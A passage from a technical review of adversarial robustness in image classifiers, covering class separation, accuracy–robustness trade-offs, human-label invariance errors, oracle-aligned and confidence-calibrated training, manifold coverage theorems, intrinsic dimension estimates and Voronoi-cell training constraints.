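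On CIFAR-10, balls around training images with different labels don't overlap until the radius reaches about 27/255. Overlap therefore cannot explain why PGD training at 16/255 gave 16 points lower clean accuracy than training at 8/255. Some balls overlap at 32/255, and some also overlap on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, where extended training still reached 90% robust accuracy. The radius at which overlap begins depends only on the closest pair of images with different labels, and a few overlapping pairs need not reduce accuracy much.

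A few bad labels can completely change the measured class separation. A single pair of identical images with different labels makes it zero, even if all other images of different classes are far apart. Yang and colleagues removed three SVHN images before computing the separation, because one image appeared twice under different labels and another was very noisy. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 4 duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100, 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet-1K, and none in CIFAR-10.

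Yang and colleagues also prove that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let the classifier compute

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\left(x, \mathcal{X}_i\right),$$

where 𝒳ᵢ is the set of all inputs of that class, and let it predict the class with the smallest value. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the input's own class stays closest. The classifier is therefore correct throughout every ball of radius less than r.

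Yang and colleagues conclude from this that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these image datasets. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) presents their argument as a reply to papers that call the trade-off inevitable. One of those papers, by Tsipras and colleagues, constructs a dataset on which any very accurate classifier must be fragile. Unlike the image datasets measured in the table, this one has overlapping classes and an attacker that may move most features by at least the full distance between the class averages.

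The theorem assumes that every input of every class is known, but a trainer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference matters a lot. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted a ten-step PGD attack within balls of radius 0.031 around 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test images for every robust method they tried it with. It raised the robust test accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3%, but did not improve that of plain adversarial training (43.5% before, 43.1% after).

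### When the classes have no gap

Some classes do overlap, because the same input can belong to either. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, study this case for two classes. Their reference is the Bayes classifier, which picks the more probable class at every point and so makes as few ordinary errors as possible. They compare it with the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack at radius ε, out of all possible classifiers, and prove a limit on how far apart the two decision regions can be within any bounded part of the input space:

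$$\text{displacement} \le \begin{cases} c_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners,} \\ c_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth.} \end{cases}$$

The constants depend on the data distribution, the norm and the dimension, but not on ε. The proof requires that there be some data everywhere in the region and that the difference between the two class densities grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

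The boundary moves because an input within ε of it counts as an error even when the classifier labels it correctly, since an attacker can push it across. The error under attack is therefore roughly the ordinary error plus ε times the length of the boundary, and shortening the boundary reduces the second term. In two dimensions, cutting a corner back by a distance t shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to t, which reduces that term by about εt. It also mislabels an area of about t², where the densities of the two classes differ by about t, so it adds about t³ to the ordinary error. The two effects balance when t is about √ε. Shrinking a circular boundary by a distance t also reduces the second term by about εt, but it mislabels a strip along the whole boundary, which adds about t² to the ordinary error, so the effects balance when t is about ε. Morris and colleagues use calculations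 of this kind to argue that their rates are the best possible, but they do not fully prove it.

Near a smooth boundary, the loss of ordinary accuracy is even smaller, of order ε², because the misplaced strip has a width of order ε and the two classes are almost equally likely within it.

This is reassuring about small increases in a small radius, but it gives no figure for 16/255 because the constants are unknown. The theorem also allows classifiers to take any shape, which a trained network cannot do. Morris and colleagues prove the same rates for finite datasets, but they need at least about ε^(−3d/2) examples. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and a radius of 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 examples. The theorem excludes classes with a gap between them, so it does not cover datasets separated in the way Yang and colleagues describe.

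### Labels that change where no example lies

All of these results consider only the labels in the data. People can also label images that no dataset contains, and some of those images lie inside the balls. A network makes an invariance error when it keeps its label although the true label has changed. In an example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust networks still classified it as a 3.

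No choice of radius removes the problem if the distance does not match human judgement. Let h be the distance from an image to the nearest one that people would label differently. Some images further away than h still show the original object. Training with a radius less than h does not stop the network from misclassifying those images, while training with a radius greater than h requires the wrong label for the nearest image whose label has changed. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, an ℓ2 change of length 19 is enough to replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is hardly visible.

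If a distance always matched human judgement, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every image, by giving it the class of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

To find out how often labels change within the usual MNIST radii, they built altered digits without reference to any network:

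1. Take a random test digit, and search the dataset for digits of other classes, allowing small rotations and shifts.
2. Pick the one closest to the test digit.
3. Change the test digit towards it, as far as the perturbation budget allows.

They made 100 such images for each setting. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand, using a program that enforced the budget. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A digit's label counted as changed only if at least 70% of the people agreed on the same new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

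At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the label changed for 21% of the automatically altered digits and 26% of the hand-edited ones. At 0.4, it changed for 37% and 88% respectively. These are lower bounds on the share of digits whose label can change, since a better editor might succeed on more. No two training balls with different labels overlap at 0.3, yet the ball contained a different digit in about a quarter of cases, which checking the training set for overlaps would not have revealed.

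Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the images that had changed label. At 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of them, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at 0.3 gave the new label for none. The sample is small because most of the altered digits had kept their label. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii matched people's labels less often, and even those trained at radii below 0.1 matched them less often than an ordinary network did.

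Certification does not help, because it proves that the label stays constant even where it should change. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels on 12%. The proof is correct, but even a network with 100% certified accuracy at 0.4 could not exceed 12% on the hand-edited digits, because people had relabelled the other 88%. The robust accuracy that extended training reached at 0.4 also rewards the network for keeping labels that people would change.

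A network this rigid can still do well on the test set, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the way MNIST was cleaned. The digits are centred and straightened, so the test set contains few of the awkward images that would expose the error. Cleaning can also make an irrelevant feature predictive. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and it remains predictive under changes of 0.4 per pixel.

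In a toy dataset that makes this precise, one feature, equal to plus or minus ½, defines the true label. A second feature, equal to plus or minus 1, is almost unrelated to the label in the real world, but in a cleaned dataset it agrees with the label with probability about 1 − α/2, for a small α. A classifier that uses only the second feature has robust accuracy of 1 − α/2 at a radius of 0.99. However, an attacker can change the true label by moving the first feature by a little over ½, and the classifier's prediction stays the same.

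If irrelevant features are the cause, varying them in training should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, and these networks agreed with people more often. Those trained at large radii still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

No comparable study of robust networks exists for CIFAR-10, but Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that labels change there too. Sharif and colleagues (2018) found that changes of 25/255, just below the 27/255 radius at which training balls first meet, could reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. Tsipras and colleagues showed that changes of 32/255 can gradually turn an image of one class into another. The networks that Shaeiri and colleagues extended to 32/255 were therefore being trained to ignore changes that can alter an image's class.

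### Training differently on the two kinds of perturbation

Addepalli and colleagues show CIFAR-10 adversarial images at a radius of 16/255. Some look unchanged, but in others a frog has begun to look like a deer. The researchers believe contrast matters, because their low-contrast images change appearance at smaller radii than their high-contrast ones. They judged this by looking at examples and did not test it on people.

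Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (the "oracle" is the human labeller), handles perturbations that preserve the label separately from those that may change it. It increases the radius on the schedule described in the previous section. Up to a radius of 12/255, it treats every perturbation as label-preserving. From 12/255 to 16/255, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

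**Label-changing steps.** The attack maximises the cross-entropy loss within a reference radius at least as large as the final training radius, which gives a perturbation δ′. The method then cuts δ′ back to the current radius, which gives δ. Writing f for the network's output probabilities, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\big\|\; w f(x) + (1-w) f(x+\delta')\big).$$

The target is a weighted average of the network's predictions for the original image and for the more heavily altered one. The weight on the original's prediction, w, starts at 1 and falls to 0.8 by the end of training. Suppose the network gives the original a 90% probability of frog and 5% of deer, and gives the heavily altered image 20% and 70%. At w = 0.8 the target is 76% frog and 18% deer, so training may lower the probability the network gives to frog but does not push it to predict deer instead.

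**Label-preserving steps.** Here the attack maximises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \mu\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta),$$

where LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how differently a network's internal layers respond to two images. The second term penalises perturbations that make the image look different, and its weight μ rises from 0 to 1. The training loss then pulls the prediction for the altered image fully back to the prediction for the original:

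$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta)\,\big\|\, f(x)\big).$$

Both kinds of step also include the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image.

The table compares the method with AWP, the strongest of the older methods in the previous section. The last column gives results for two attacks that don't use gradients, Square Attack and RayS. Addepalli and colleagues treat the images from these attacks as label-preserving, because attacks that follow a robust network's gradients tend to add features of another class.

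| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | No gradients, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP, smaller network | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Oracle-Aligned, smaller network | 80.2% | 50.9% | 22.1% | 29.6% |
| AWP, larger network | 85.4% | 56.2% | 23.1% | 30.9% |
| Oracle-Aligned, larger network | 85.3% | 58.0% | 26.6% | 35.3% |

The method improves robustness at both radii with almost no loss of clean accuracy. These 2022 results, obtained without extra training data, are well below the current record at 8/255.

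The two special losses account for only part of the gain. Without them, the method becomes the scheduled training from the previous section. Adding them raises clean accuracy by three points and accuracy under the GAMA attack at 8/255 by about one, but lowers accuracy under the same attack at 16/255 by about two. The network may now change its answer on images whose true class has changed, as intended, or it may be less robust. Accuracy under GAMA doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because every change of label counts as an error. The method's lead over AWP is larger on high-contrast images, which fits the first explanation.

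The main weakness is that no person labels any of the altered images. In the label-changing steps, the network's own prediction for x + δ′ replaces human judgement, but the attack selects δ′ to lower the network's confidence in the correct label. If people would still see a frog, the target trains the network towards its own mistake. Addepalli and colleagues rely on the observation that large perturbations generated against a robust network tend to look like the class it predicts, and keeping w at 0.8 or above limits the damage when they don't. The perceptual distance is circular in a similar way, because they compute it with a running average of the network in training. (A standard, non-robust network could not distinguish the two kinds of perturbation.) A change that barely affects this network's response therefore counts as small, even if a person would notice it. A labelling study like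 the one by Tramèr and colleagues could test whether the method reduces invariance errors, but Addepalli and colleagues did not run one.

### Lowering confidence with distance

Stutz and colleagues avoid deciding which label an altered image should have. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains the network to become less confident as an attack moves away from an example, and then to reject inputs on which it has low confidence. In each batch, half the examples stay unaltered and keep their labels. For the other half:

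1. Search the ball for the perturbation δ that gives the highest probability to any wrong class.
2. Replace the label with a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all C classes. The correct label has weight λ(δ), which shrinks with distance.
3. Train on the altered image with this mixture as the target.

In symbols, if e_y is the distribution that puts all its probability on the correct class, the target is

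$$\lambda(\delta)\,e_y + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{C}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10, which makes the correct class's target probability fall steeply with distance from the centre of the ball. With ten classes, it is 41% at a tenth of the radius and barely more than 10% at half the radius. At the full radius, all classes have the same target probability. Stutz and colleagues hope that the network will also be uncertain beyond the ball, where a confident answer would have little basis.

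This also resolves the two-point problem from the start of the section. When the attacker moves b onto a, the target there is split equally between the two labels, so the unaltered example at a determines the prediction, and the classifier gets both points right.

In use, the network rejects every input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of correctly classified unaltered images pass, and they let the adversarially trained networks reject inputs the same way. They then ran seven kinds of attack with many restarts. They counted an image as an error if any attempt produced a wrong answer that passed the threshold. The table gives these error rates. They trained each network at the smaller of its two radii.

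| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 100.0% | 11.9% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | 48.3% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, 0.06 | 87.1% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 59.9% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.06 | 90.3% | 92.4% |

Beyond the training radius, CCAT does far better than adversarial training on MNIST and SVHN, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10. It does better on CIFAR-10 when the attack uses a different norm, with an error of 52.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 2, compared with 98.3% for adversarial training. Its error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, before any rejection, is also lower, at 10.1% compared with 19.4%.

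These errors are not comparable with robust accuracy in the earlier tables, because a rejected attack counts as a success for the defender. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering can still do so. When a perturbation turns a 3 into a clear 5, rejecting the image avoids an invariance error but does not give the right answer.

CCAT is also harder to test than adversarial training. On SVHN at 0.03, the most successful single attack produced an error of 23.6%, and all the attacks together produced 39.1%. For a network adversarially trained on batches in which half the inputs were unaltered, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%, so one attack found nearly all the errors. Against CCAT, different attempts found errors that others had missed, so its true error rates are probably higher than those in the table.

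## How little of the data's surroundings small balls cover

A small radius avoids conflicts between classes, but it leaves most of the input space unconstrained. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) worked out how much of the region around the data the training balls can cover, and how many examples are needed to cover all of it. Their 2019 paper on Voronoi constraints restates the main results as four theorems.

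### Manifolds, tubes and the decision axis

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model the natural images of each class as a manifold, a smooth k-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional input space. For a handwritten digit, the k dimensions might include slant and stroke width, while d is the number of pixels. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. For example, a curve in three-dimensional space has k = 1 and codimension 2.

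The tubular neighbourhood of radius ε, or tube, contains every point within ε of the manifold. A robust classifier must label every point in the tube correctly when attackers can perturb any natural image by up to ε. The tube has all d dimensions, even when the manifold has very few.

The decision axis is the set of points where two or more classes tie for nearest. It is as far from the data as a boundary between classes can be. If two classes lie on circles with the same centre and radii of 1 and 3, the decision axis is the circle of radius 2.

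Let R be the smallest distance from the data to the decision axis. R is half the smallest distance between two class manifolds, because the midpoint of the closest pair of points lies on the axis. For any ε below R, a classifier that uses the decision axis as its boundary is correct on the whole tube. In the ℓ∞ norm, R is at most half the class separation from the previous section, since images outside the dataset could be closer together than any in it.

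The decision axis depends on the norm, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove for two spheres with the same centre. If the radii are 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the ℓ2 axis is a sphere at distance 1 from both. In the ℓ∞ norm, a ball is a cube, whose corners are √784 = 28 times as far from its centre as its faces are. A cube resting on top of the inner sphere touches the outer one when its half-width is 0.098. Its centre lies on the ℓ∞ axis, so the best ℓ∞ boundary comes within a Euclidean distance of 0.098 of the inner sphere. This is another reason why robustness to ℓ∞ attacks transfers only partly to ℓ2 attacks.

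### How dense the examples must be

A set of examples is a δ-cover of the manifold if every point on the manifold is within δ of some example. Here δ is a distance, not a perturbation. A smaller δ requires denser examples.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as an idealised learner that classifies every point within R of a training example correctly and may classify other points in any way. This favours adversarial training, because R is the largest radius at which balls around two classes are certain not to overlap. They compare this ball learner with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example.

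Suppose the examples form a δ-cover, and let q be any point in the tube.

1. Some point p on the manifold of q's class is within ε of q.
2. Some training example x of that class is within δ of p, so x is within ε + δ of q.
3. The ball learner labels q correctly if x is within R of q, which holds whenever ε + δ ≤ R.
4. Every example of another class is at least 2R from p, and so at least 2R − ε from q. Nearest neighbours therefore label q correctly if ε + δ is less than 2R − ε.

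Leaving ties aside, the sufficient conditions are

$$\delta \le R - \varepsilon \ \text{ (ball learner)}, \qquad \delta \le 2(R - \varepsilon) \ \text{ (nearest neighbours)}.$$

A nearest-neighbour classifier can work with examples twice as far apart because it only compares distances. A point can be further than R from every example of its own class and still get the right label, as long as all examples of other classes are even further away.

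The number of examples in a cover grows roughly as 1/δᵏ, so halving δ multiplies this number by about 2ᵏ. But the two conditions are only sufficient, so comparing them does not prove that the ball learner needs more examples. It might often succeed with fewer than its condition specifies. To prove that it needs more, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell analyse a case where they can work out exactly what each method needs.

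### Two parallel plates

If each class is a flat k-dimensional plate and the two plates are a distance 2 apart, the decision axis lies halfway between them, so R = 1. By Pythagoras, a point q at height ε above the first plate, directly over a spot δ from the nearest example, is √(ε² + δ²) from that example.

The ball learner guarantees the label of q only if this distance is at most 1. Nearest neighbours could fail if the other plate has an example directly opposite q, at a distance of 2 − ε. The two requirements are

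$$\varepsilon^2 + \delta^2 \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \delta \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \varepsilon^2 + \delta^2 \le (2-\varepsilon)^2 \;\Rightarrow\; \delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}.$$

On plates much wider than δ, the number of examples is proportional to 1/δᵏ with the same constant in both cases. The ball learner therefore needs more examples by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}\right)^{k} = \left(\frac{4}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^{k/2}.$$

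| ε | Largest δ, ball learner | Largest δ, nearest neighbours | Ratio of examples, k = 2 | Ratio of examples, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.897 | 3.6 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 1.414 | 2.7 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 0.632 | 2.1 | 41 |

Since ε is below 1, the ratio is always greater than 2^(k/2), which is 32 for k = 10. The 2018 paper gives a lower bound of exactly 2^(k/2), while the 2019 paper gives Ω(2^(k/2)), or at least a constant times that. The later version is safer because the number of examples on a small plate follows 1/δᵏ only up to a constant factor. This case implies the theorem that some algorithm needs fewer examples than the ball learner by a factor exponential in k.

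The spacing for nearest neighbours assumes the worst placement of the examples. If the examples on the two plates face each other exactly, the boundary between their Voronoi cells is the plane halfway between the plates. One example on each plate is then enough for nearest neighbours to label both tubes correctly at every ε below 1. This alignment doesn't help the ball learner, so the table if anything understates the advantage of nearest neighbours.

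Both methods still need a very large number of examples. To cover a ten-dimensional plate 20 units wide with a regular grid at ε = 0.5, the ball learner needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ and nearest neighbours about 3 × 10¹³. Other arrangements can cover the plate with fewer examples than a grid, but even nearest neighbours would need at least about 10¹¹ with any arrangement.

### The volume outside the balls

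The fourth theorem compares volumes in the ℓ2 norm. Let V_j be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in j dimensions. N training balls of radius ε have a total volume of at most N V_d εᵈ, with equality if none of them overlap. To measure the tube, place a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε at each point of the manifold, at right angles to it, and add up the volumes. This gives V_{d−k} ε^(d−k) times the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, written vol(M). Dividing the first by the second gives

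$$\text{share of the tube covered} \;\le\; \frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{N\varepsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}(M)} \;\approx\; \left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{N\varepsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}.$$

With N fixed, this share goes to zero as the codimension grows. The theorem requires ε to be small enough that the perpendicular balls do not overlap. The proof omits a curvature correction, which can make the tube slightly smaller but matters less at high codimension.

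Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a dataset called PLANES that makes the bound easy to compute. It consists of two square plates, 20 units wide and 2 apart, in a space with any number of extra dimensions. Each plate has 225 training examples on a grid with a spacing of √2. Balls of radius 1 around them cover both plates, since even the centre of a grid square is exactly 1 from its corners. With k = 2, the ratio V_d/V_{d−2} is 2π/d, so ignoring the edges of the plates

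$$\text{share of the tube covered} \;\le\; \frac{2\pi}{d}\cdot\frac{225}{400} \approx \frac{3.53}{d}.$$

The balls cover at most 29% of the tube of radius 1 at codimension 10 (d = 12), and at most 0.7% at codimension 500 (d = 502).

The share is so small because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. At codimension 500, half of the tube is more than 0.9986 away from the plate. By Pythagoras, a point at that height is inside a training ball only if it is within 0.053 of an example, measured along the plate, and the examples are 1.41 apart. At codimension 10, the corresponding height is 0.933 and the distance along the plate is 0.36, so the balls cover far more of the tube.

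Adding examples increases coverage slowly. The 2018 paper proves that covering the whole tube of one plate takes at least 764 balls of radius 1 at codimension 10, and about 32,000 at codimension 500. If the balls must be centred on the plate, no finite number is enough, because a point at height 1 is within distance 1 of only one point of the plate, the one directly beneath it.

### When the training balls are wider than the tube

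The extreme figures for PLANES depend on the balls and the tube having the same radius. The idealised learner in the first three theorems has balls of radius R and is judged on a thinner tube, and neither of its conditions involves the codimension. Suppose the training balls have radius r and the tube has a smaller radius ε. On flat plates, the balls cover the tube if

$$\delta \le \sqrt{r^2 - \varepsilon^2}.$$

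On PLANES, again ignoring the edges, the balls of radius 1 cover at least 96% of the tube of radius 0.5 at every codimension. They can miss only points above the middle of a grid square.

This is an argument for training at a larger radius than the one at which the network must be robust. In ten dimensions, a ball learner judged at radius 0.5 needs about 15,000 times fewer examples if its training radius is 1 instead of 0.6. Switching to nearest neighbours reduces the number by a factor of only 135. Training at a larger radius requires a gap between ε and R, though, and people may stop agreeing with the original label at distances well below R.

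Coverage also depends on the norm. In the ℓ∞ norm the training balls are cubes, and the plates in PLANES line up with the coordinate axes, so a cube of half-width 1 around an example covers everything above its part of the plate, up to height 1. Together the cubes cover the whole tube at any codimension, again apart from the edges. Image manifolds are unlikely to line up with the pixel axes so neatly. Still, the volume theorem is about ℓ2 balls and does not directly apply to the ℓ∞ radii used in most experiments on images.

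### What a trained network does outside the balls

All of these results assume that the learner might get any point outside the balls wrong. They show limits on what the ball constraint can guarantee, but a trained network's outputs at different points are not independent. For the two plates, a boundary halfway between them satisfies the constraint in every ball and is also correct in the rest of both tubes. A network biased towards simple boundaries could learn it from a few examples.

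The CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained is somewhere in between. It does much better on test images than the ball constraint guarantees, but it is robust around fewer than half as many test images as training images.

Codimension does affect real networks with ordinary training. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained small networks on two concentric circles in a space where every other coordinate was zero, and robustness fell steadily as they added more of these coordinates. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a similar result for two-layer networks. A larger gap between d and k makes the network more vulnerable to perturbations that leave the manifold, but does not hurt accuracy on the data itself.

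A short calculation suggests why. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies. If that value is zero in every example, plain gradient descent leaves the weight at its random starting value. Each coordinate that is always zero therefore gives the attacker more random weights to exploit. Adversarial examples have non-zero values in those coordinates, so adversarial training does correct the weights. A corrected weight affects the network's output everywhere, not just in the ball that led to the correction, so robustness can spread beyond the balls. An argument about volume cannot account for this.

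Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of attacks on the circles. At codimension 1, 88% of adversarial perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the data, compared with about 11% of random directions. This is good evidence that attacks on these networks leave the manifold. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but almost every random direction there is also within 10° of perpendicular, so that result adds no evidence.

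A network also has to be large enough to represent the boundary. Many networks use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear, so with two inputs the decision boundary consists of straight segments. To separate circles of radius 1 and 3 and stay ε away from both, the boundary needs at least

$$\frac{\pi}{\arccos\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{3-\varepsilon}\right)}$$

segments. The minimum is 3 when ε is zero, 4 at 0.5, 8 at 0.9 and 23 at 0.99. For spheres with the same radii in d dimensions, the 2018 paper proves a lower bound on the number of linear pieces that grows exponentially with d once ε is above 0.5. Training closer to R therefore takes a larger network as well as more examples.

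### Whether images form clean, separate manifolds

The theorems assume that each class lies exactly on a low-dimensional manifold and that there is a gap between the classes. The evidence for low dimension is fairly good. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from the distances between neighbouring images. If images are spread evenly over a k-dimensional surface, the number within distance t of a given image grows as tᵏ. Writing T_j for the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and using n neighbours, the estimate at one image is

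$$\hat{k} = \left[\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{T_n}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

When the nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is high. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates from many images and repeated the calculation with 3 to 20 neighbours. They got 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images each have 150,528 values. As a check, they generated pictures of dogs with a network that had ten free inputs, and the estimates were close to ten.

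Other estimators give different numbers. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to MNIST's images of the digit 1. Seven gave between 8 and 15 dimensions, and the eighth gave 85. On photographs of a sculpted face that varied only in lighting and two camera angles, all eight gave more than the expected three dimensions, with estimates from 3.5 to 26. Even the highest estimate for the digit leaves a codimension of about 700, so the codimension is high whichever estimator is used.

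The volume bound is much more sensitive to k. For CIFAR-10, the factor (2π/(d − k))^(k/2) is about 10⁻¹⁷ if k = 13 and 10⁻³⁵ if k = 26. Converting either value into a share of the tube also requires the volume of the manifold, which nobody knows.

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, tested whether classes are disconnected from each other. They used generative models that turn random noise into images through a continuous function. The noise comes from a connected region, so a single such model cannot produce a disconnected set of images. If the classes are disconnected, training one model per class should therefore give better images for the same amount of computation.

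This improved a standard image-quality score (lower is better) from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data at random instead made both scores worse, so the gains were not simply due to having more models. But on SVHN, the random split did better than the split by class, and on CIFAR-100, separate models did much worse than one, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images per class. They also found that the estimated dimension varies between classes in every dataset except SVHN. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites both findings as evidence that many image datasets form several manifolds. However, a disconnected set can have very narrow gaps, and the experiment does not measure R.

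*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (2025) reached a different result. It trained a network to estimate the probability density of greyscale ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels, then measured the dimension around individual images. The method adds a little noise to an image and removes as much of it as possible. Only noise that leads off the data surface can be removed, so the amount left over indicates the local dimension. With noise of standard deviation between about 0.00003 and 0.1, a range that includes 8/255, the result varied from a few dimensions to nearly all 4,096. The dimension was low around images of small objects on blank backgrounds and almost full around densely textured images.

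The same model gives an image a higher probability when its contrast is lower. A path of probable images therefore connects any two images, by fading the first to uniform grey and then fading in the second. If low-contrast pictures of every class count as natural, the class manifolds meet at grey and R is zero, so the theorems no longer apply to whole classes. They could still apply to the images with normal contrast that make up most of a dataset. These results also depend on how well the network learned the density, and its estimate is above zero everywhere by construction.

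Real photographs also contain noise, which moves them off any thin surface. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a dataset of scenes photographed at several light levels, reports a low estimated dimension for the clean images and attributes the differences between light levels to noise. The geometric argument may still hold for noisy data, since the 2018 paper also proves a version of the guarantee for nearest neighbours with noisy examples.

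A more basic difficulty is that most of the quantities in the theorems cannot be measured for real images. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, point out that curvature, sampling density and the distance to the medial axis (the set of points with two nearest points on the data) are rarely observable, so researchers cannot check the constants in many guarantees. They instead measure such quantities on artificial sets of images that vary in only three or four known ways, such as rotation and size, and their method works up to four or five dimensions.

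The size of the dataset at least gives an idea of how sparse the examples are. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. A grid of them would have 2.3 images along each direction if the manifold has 13 dimensions, and 1.5 if it has 26. Halving the spacing would take about 8,000 times as many images in 13 dimensions and 67 million times as many in 26.

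## Voronoi cells as the training constraint

No realistic dataset has enough images to fill the gaps between training balls, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced the balls with Voronoi cells. A training example's Voronoi cell contains every point at least as close to that example as to any other. In their version of adversarial training, the attacker may move an example anywhere within its cell. Every point in the input space belongs to some cell, so the cells leave no gaps, however few examples there are.

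### The shape of a cell

For a training set X and an ℓp norm, the cell of an example x is

$$\mathrm{Vor}(x) = \left\{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \|x' - z\|_p \ \text{ for every other example } z \in X\right\}.$$

In the Euclidean norm, squaring both sides and cancelling ‖x′‖² turns each condition into a linear inequality:

$$2\,(z - x)\cdot x' \;\le\; \|z\|^2 - \|x\|^2.$$

The points closer to a training example x than to another example z lie on one side of a flat boundary, halfway between x and z and perpendicular to the line joining them. With n examples, each cell is convex and has at most n − 1 of these boundaries.

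A training set might contain four examples in the plane: two red, a at (0, 0) and e at (−4, 0), and two blue, b at (2, 0) and c at (0, 6). The cell of a has walls one unit to the right of a (halfway to b), two units to the left (halfway to e) and three units above (halfway to c). No example lies below a, so the cell extends downwards forever.

If every ball has the same radius, the largest radius that keeps red and blue balls from overlapping is 1, half the distance from a to b. The point (0, 2.5) is well outside all of these balls but still in the cell of a, because its distance is 2.5 from a, 3.2 from b, 3.5 from c and 4.7 from e. Ball training does not constrain this point, but Voronoi training requires it to be red. Voronoi training also requires (0, −50) to be red, although that point is only slightly closer to a than to b.

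Cells suit high codimension for the same reason. In PLANES, the dataset of two parallel plates from the previous section, the cell of an example away from the edges is a column √2 wide in both directions along the plate. The column extends halfway to the other plate and has no limit in any other direction perpendicular to the plate. Together these columns cover the whole tube of radius 1 at any codimension.

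### Three claimed advantages

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell claim that cells with different labels do not overlap, that cell size adapts to the data, and that the trainer does not have to choose a radius. Each claim needs some qualification.

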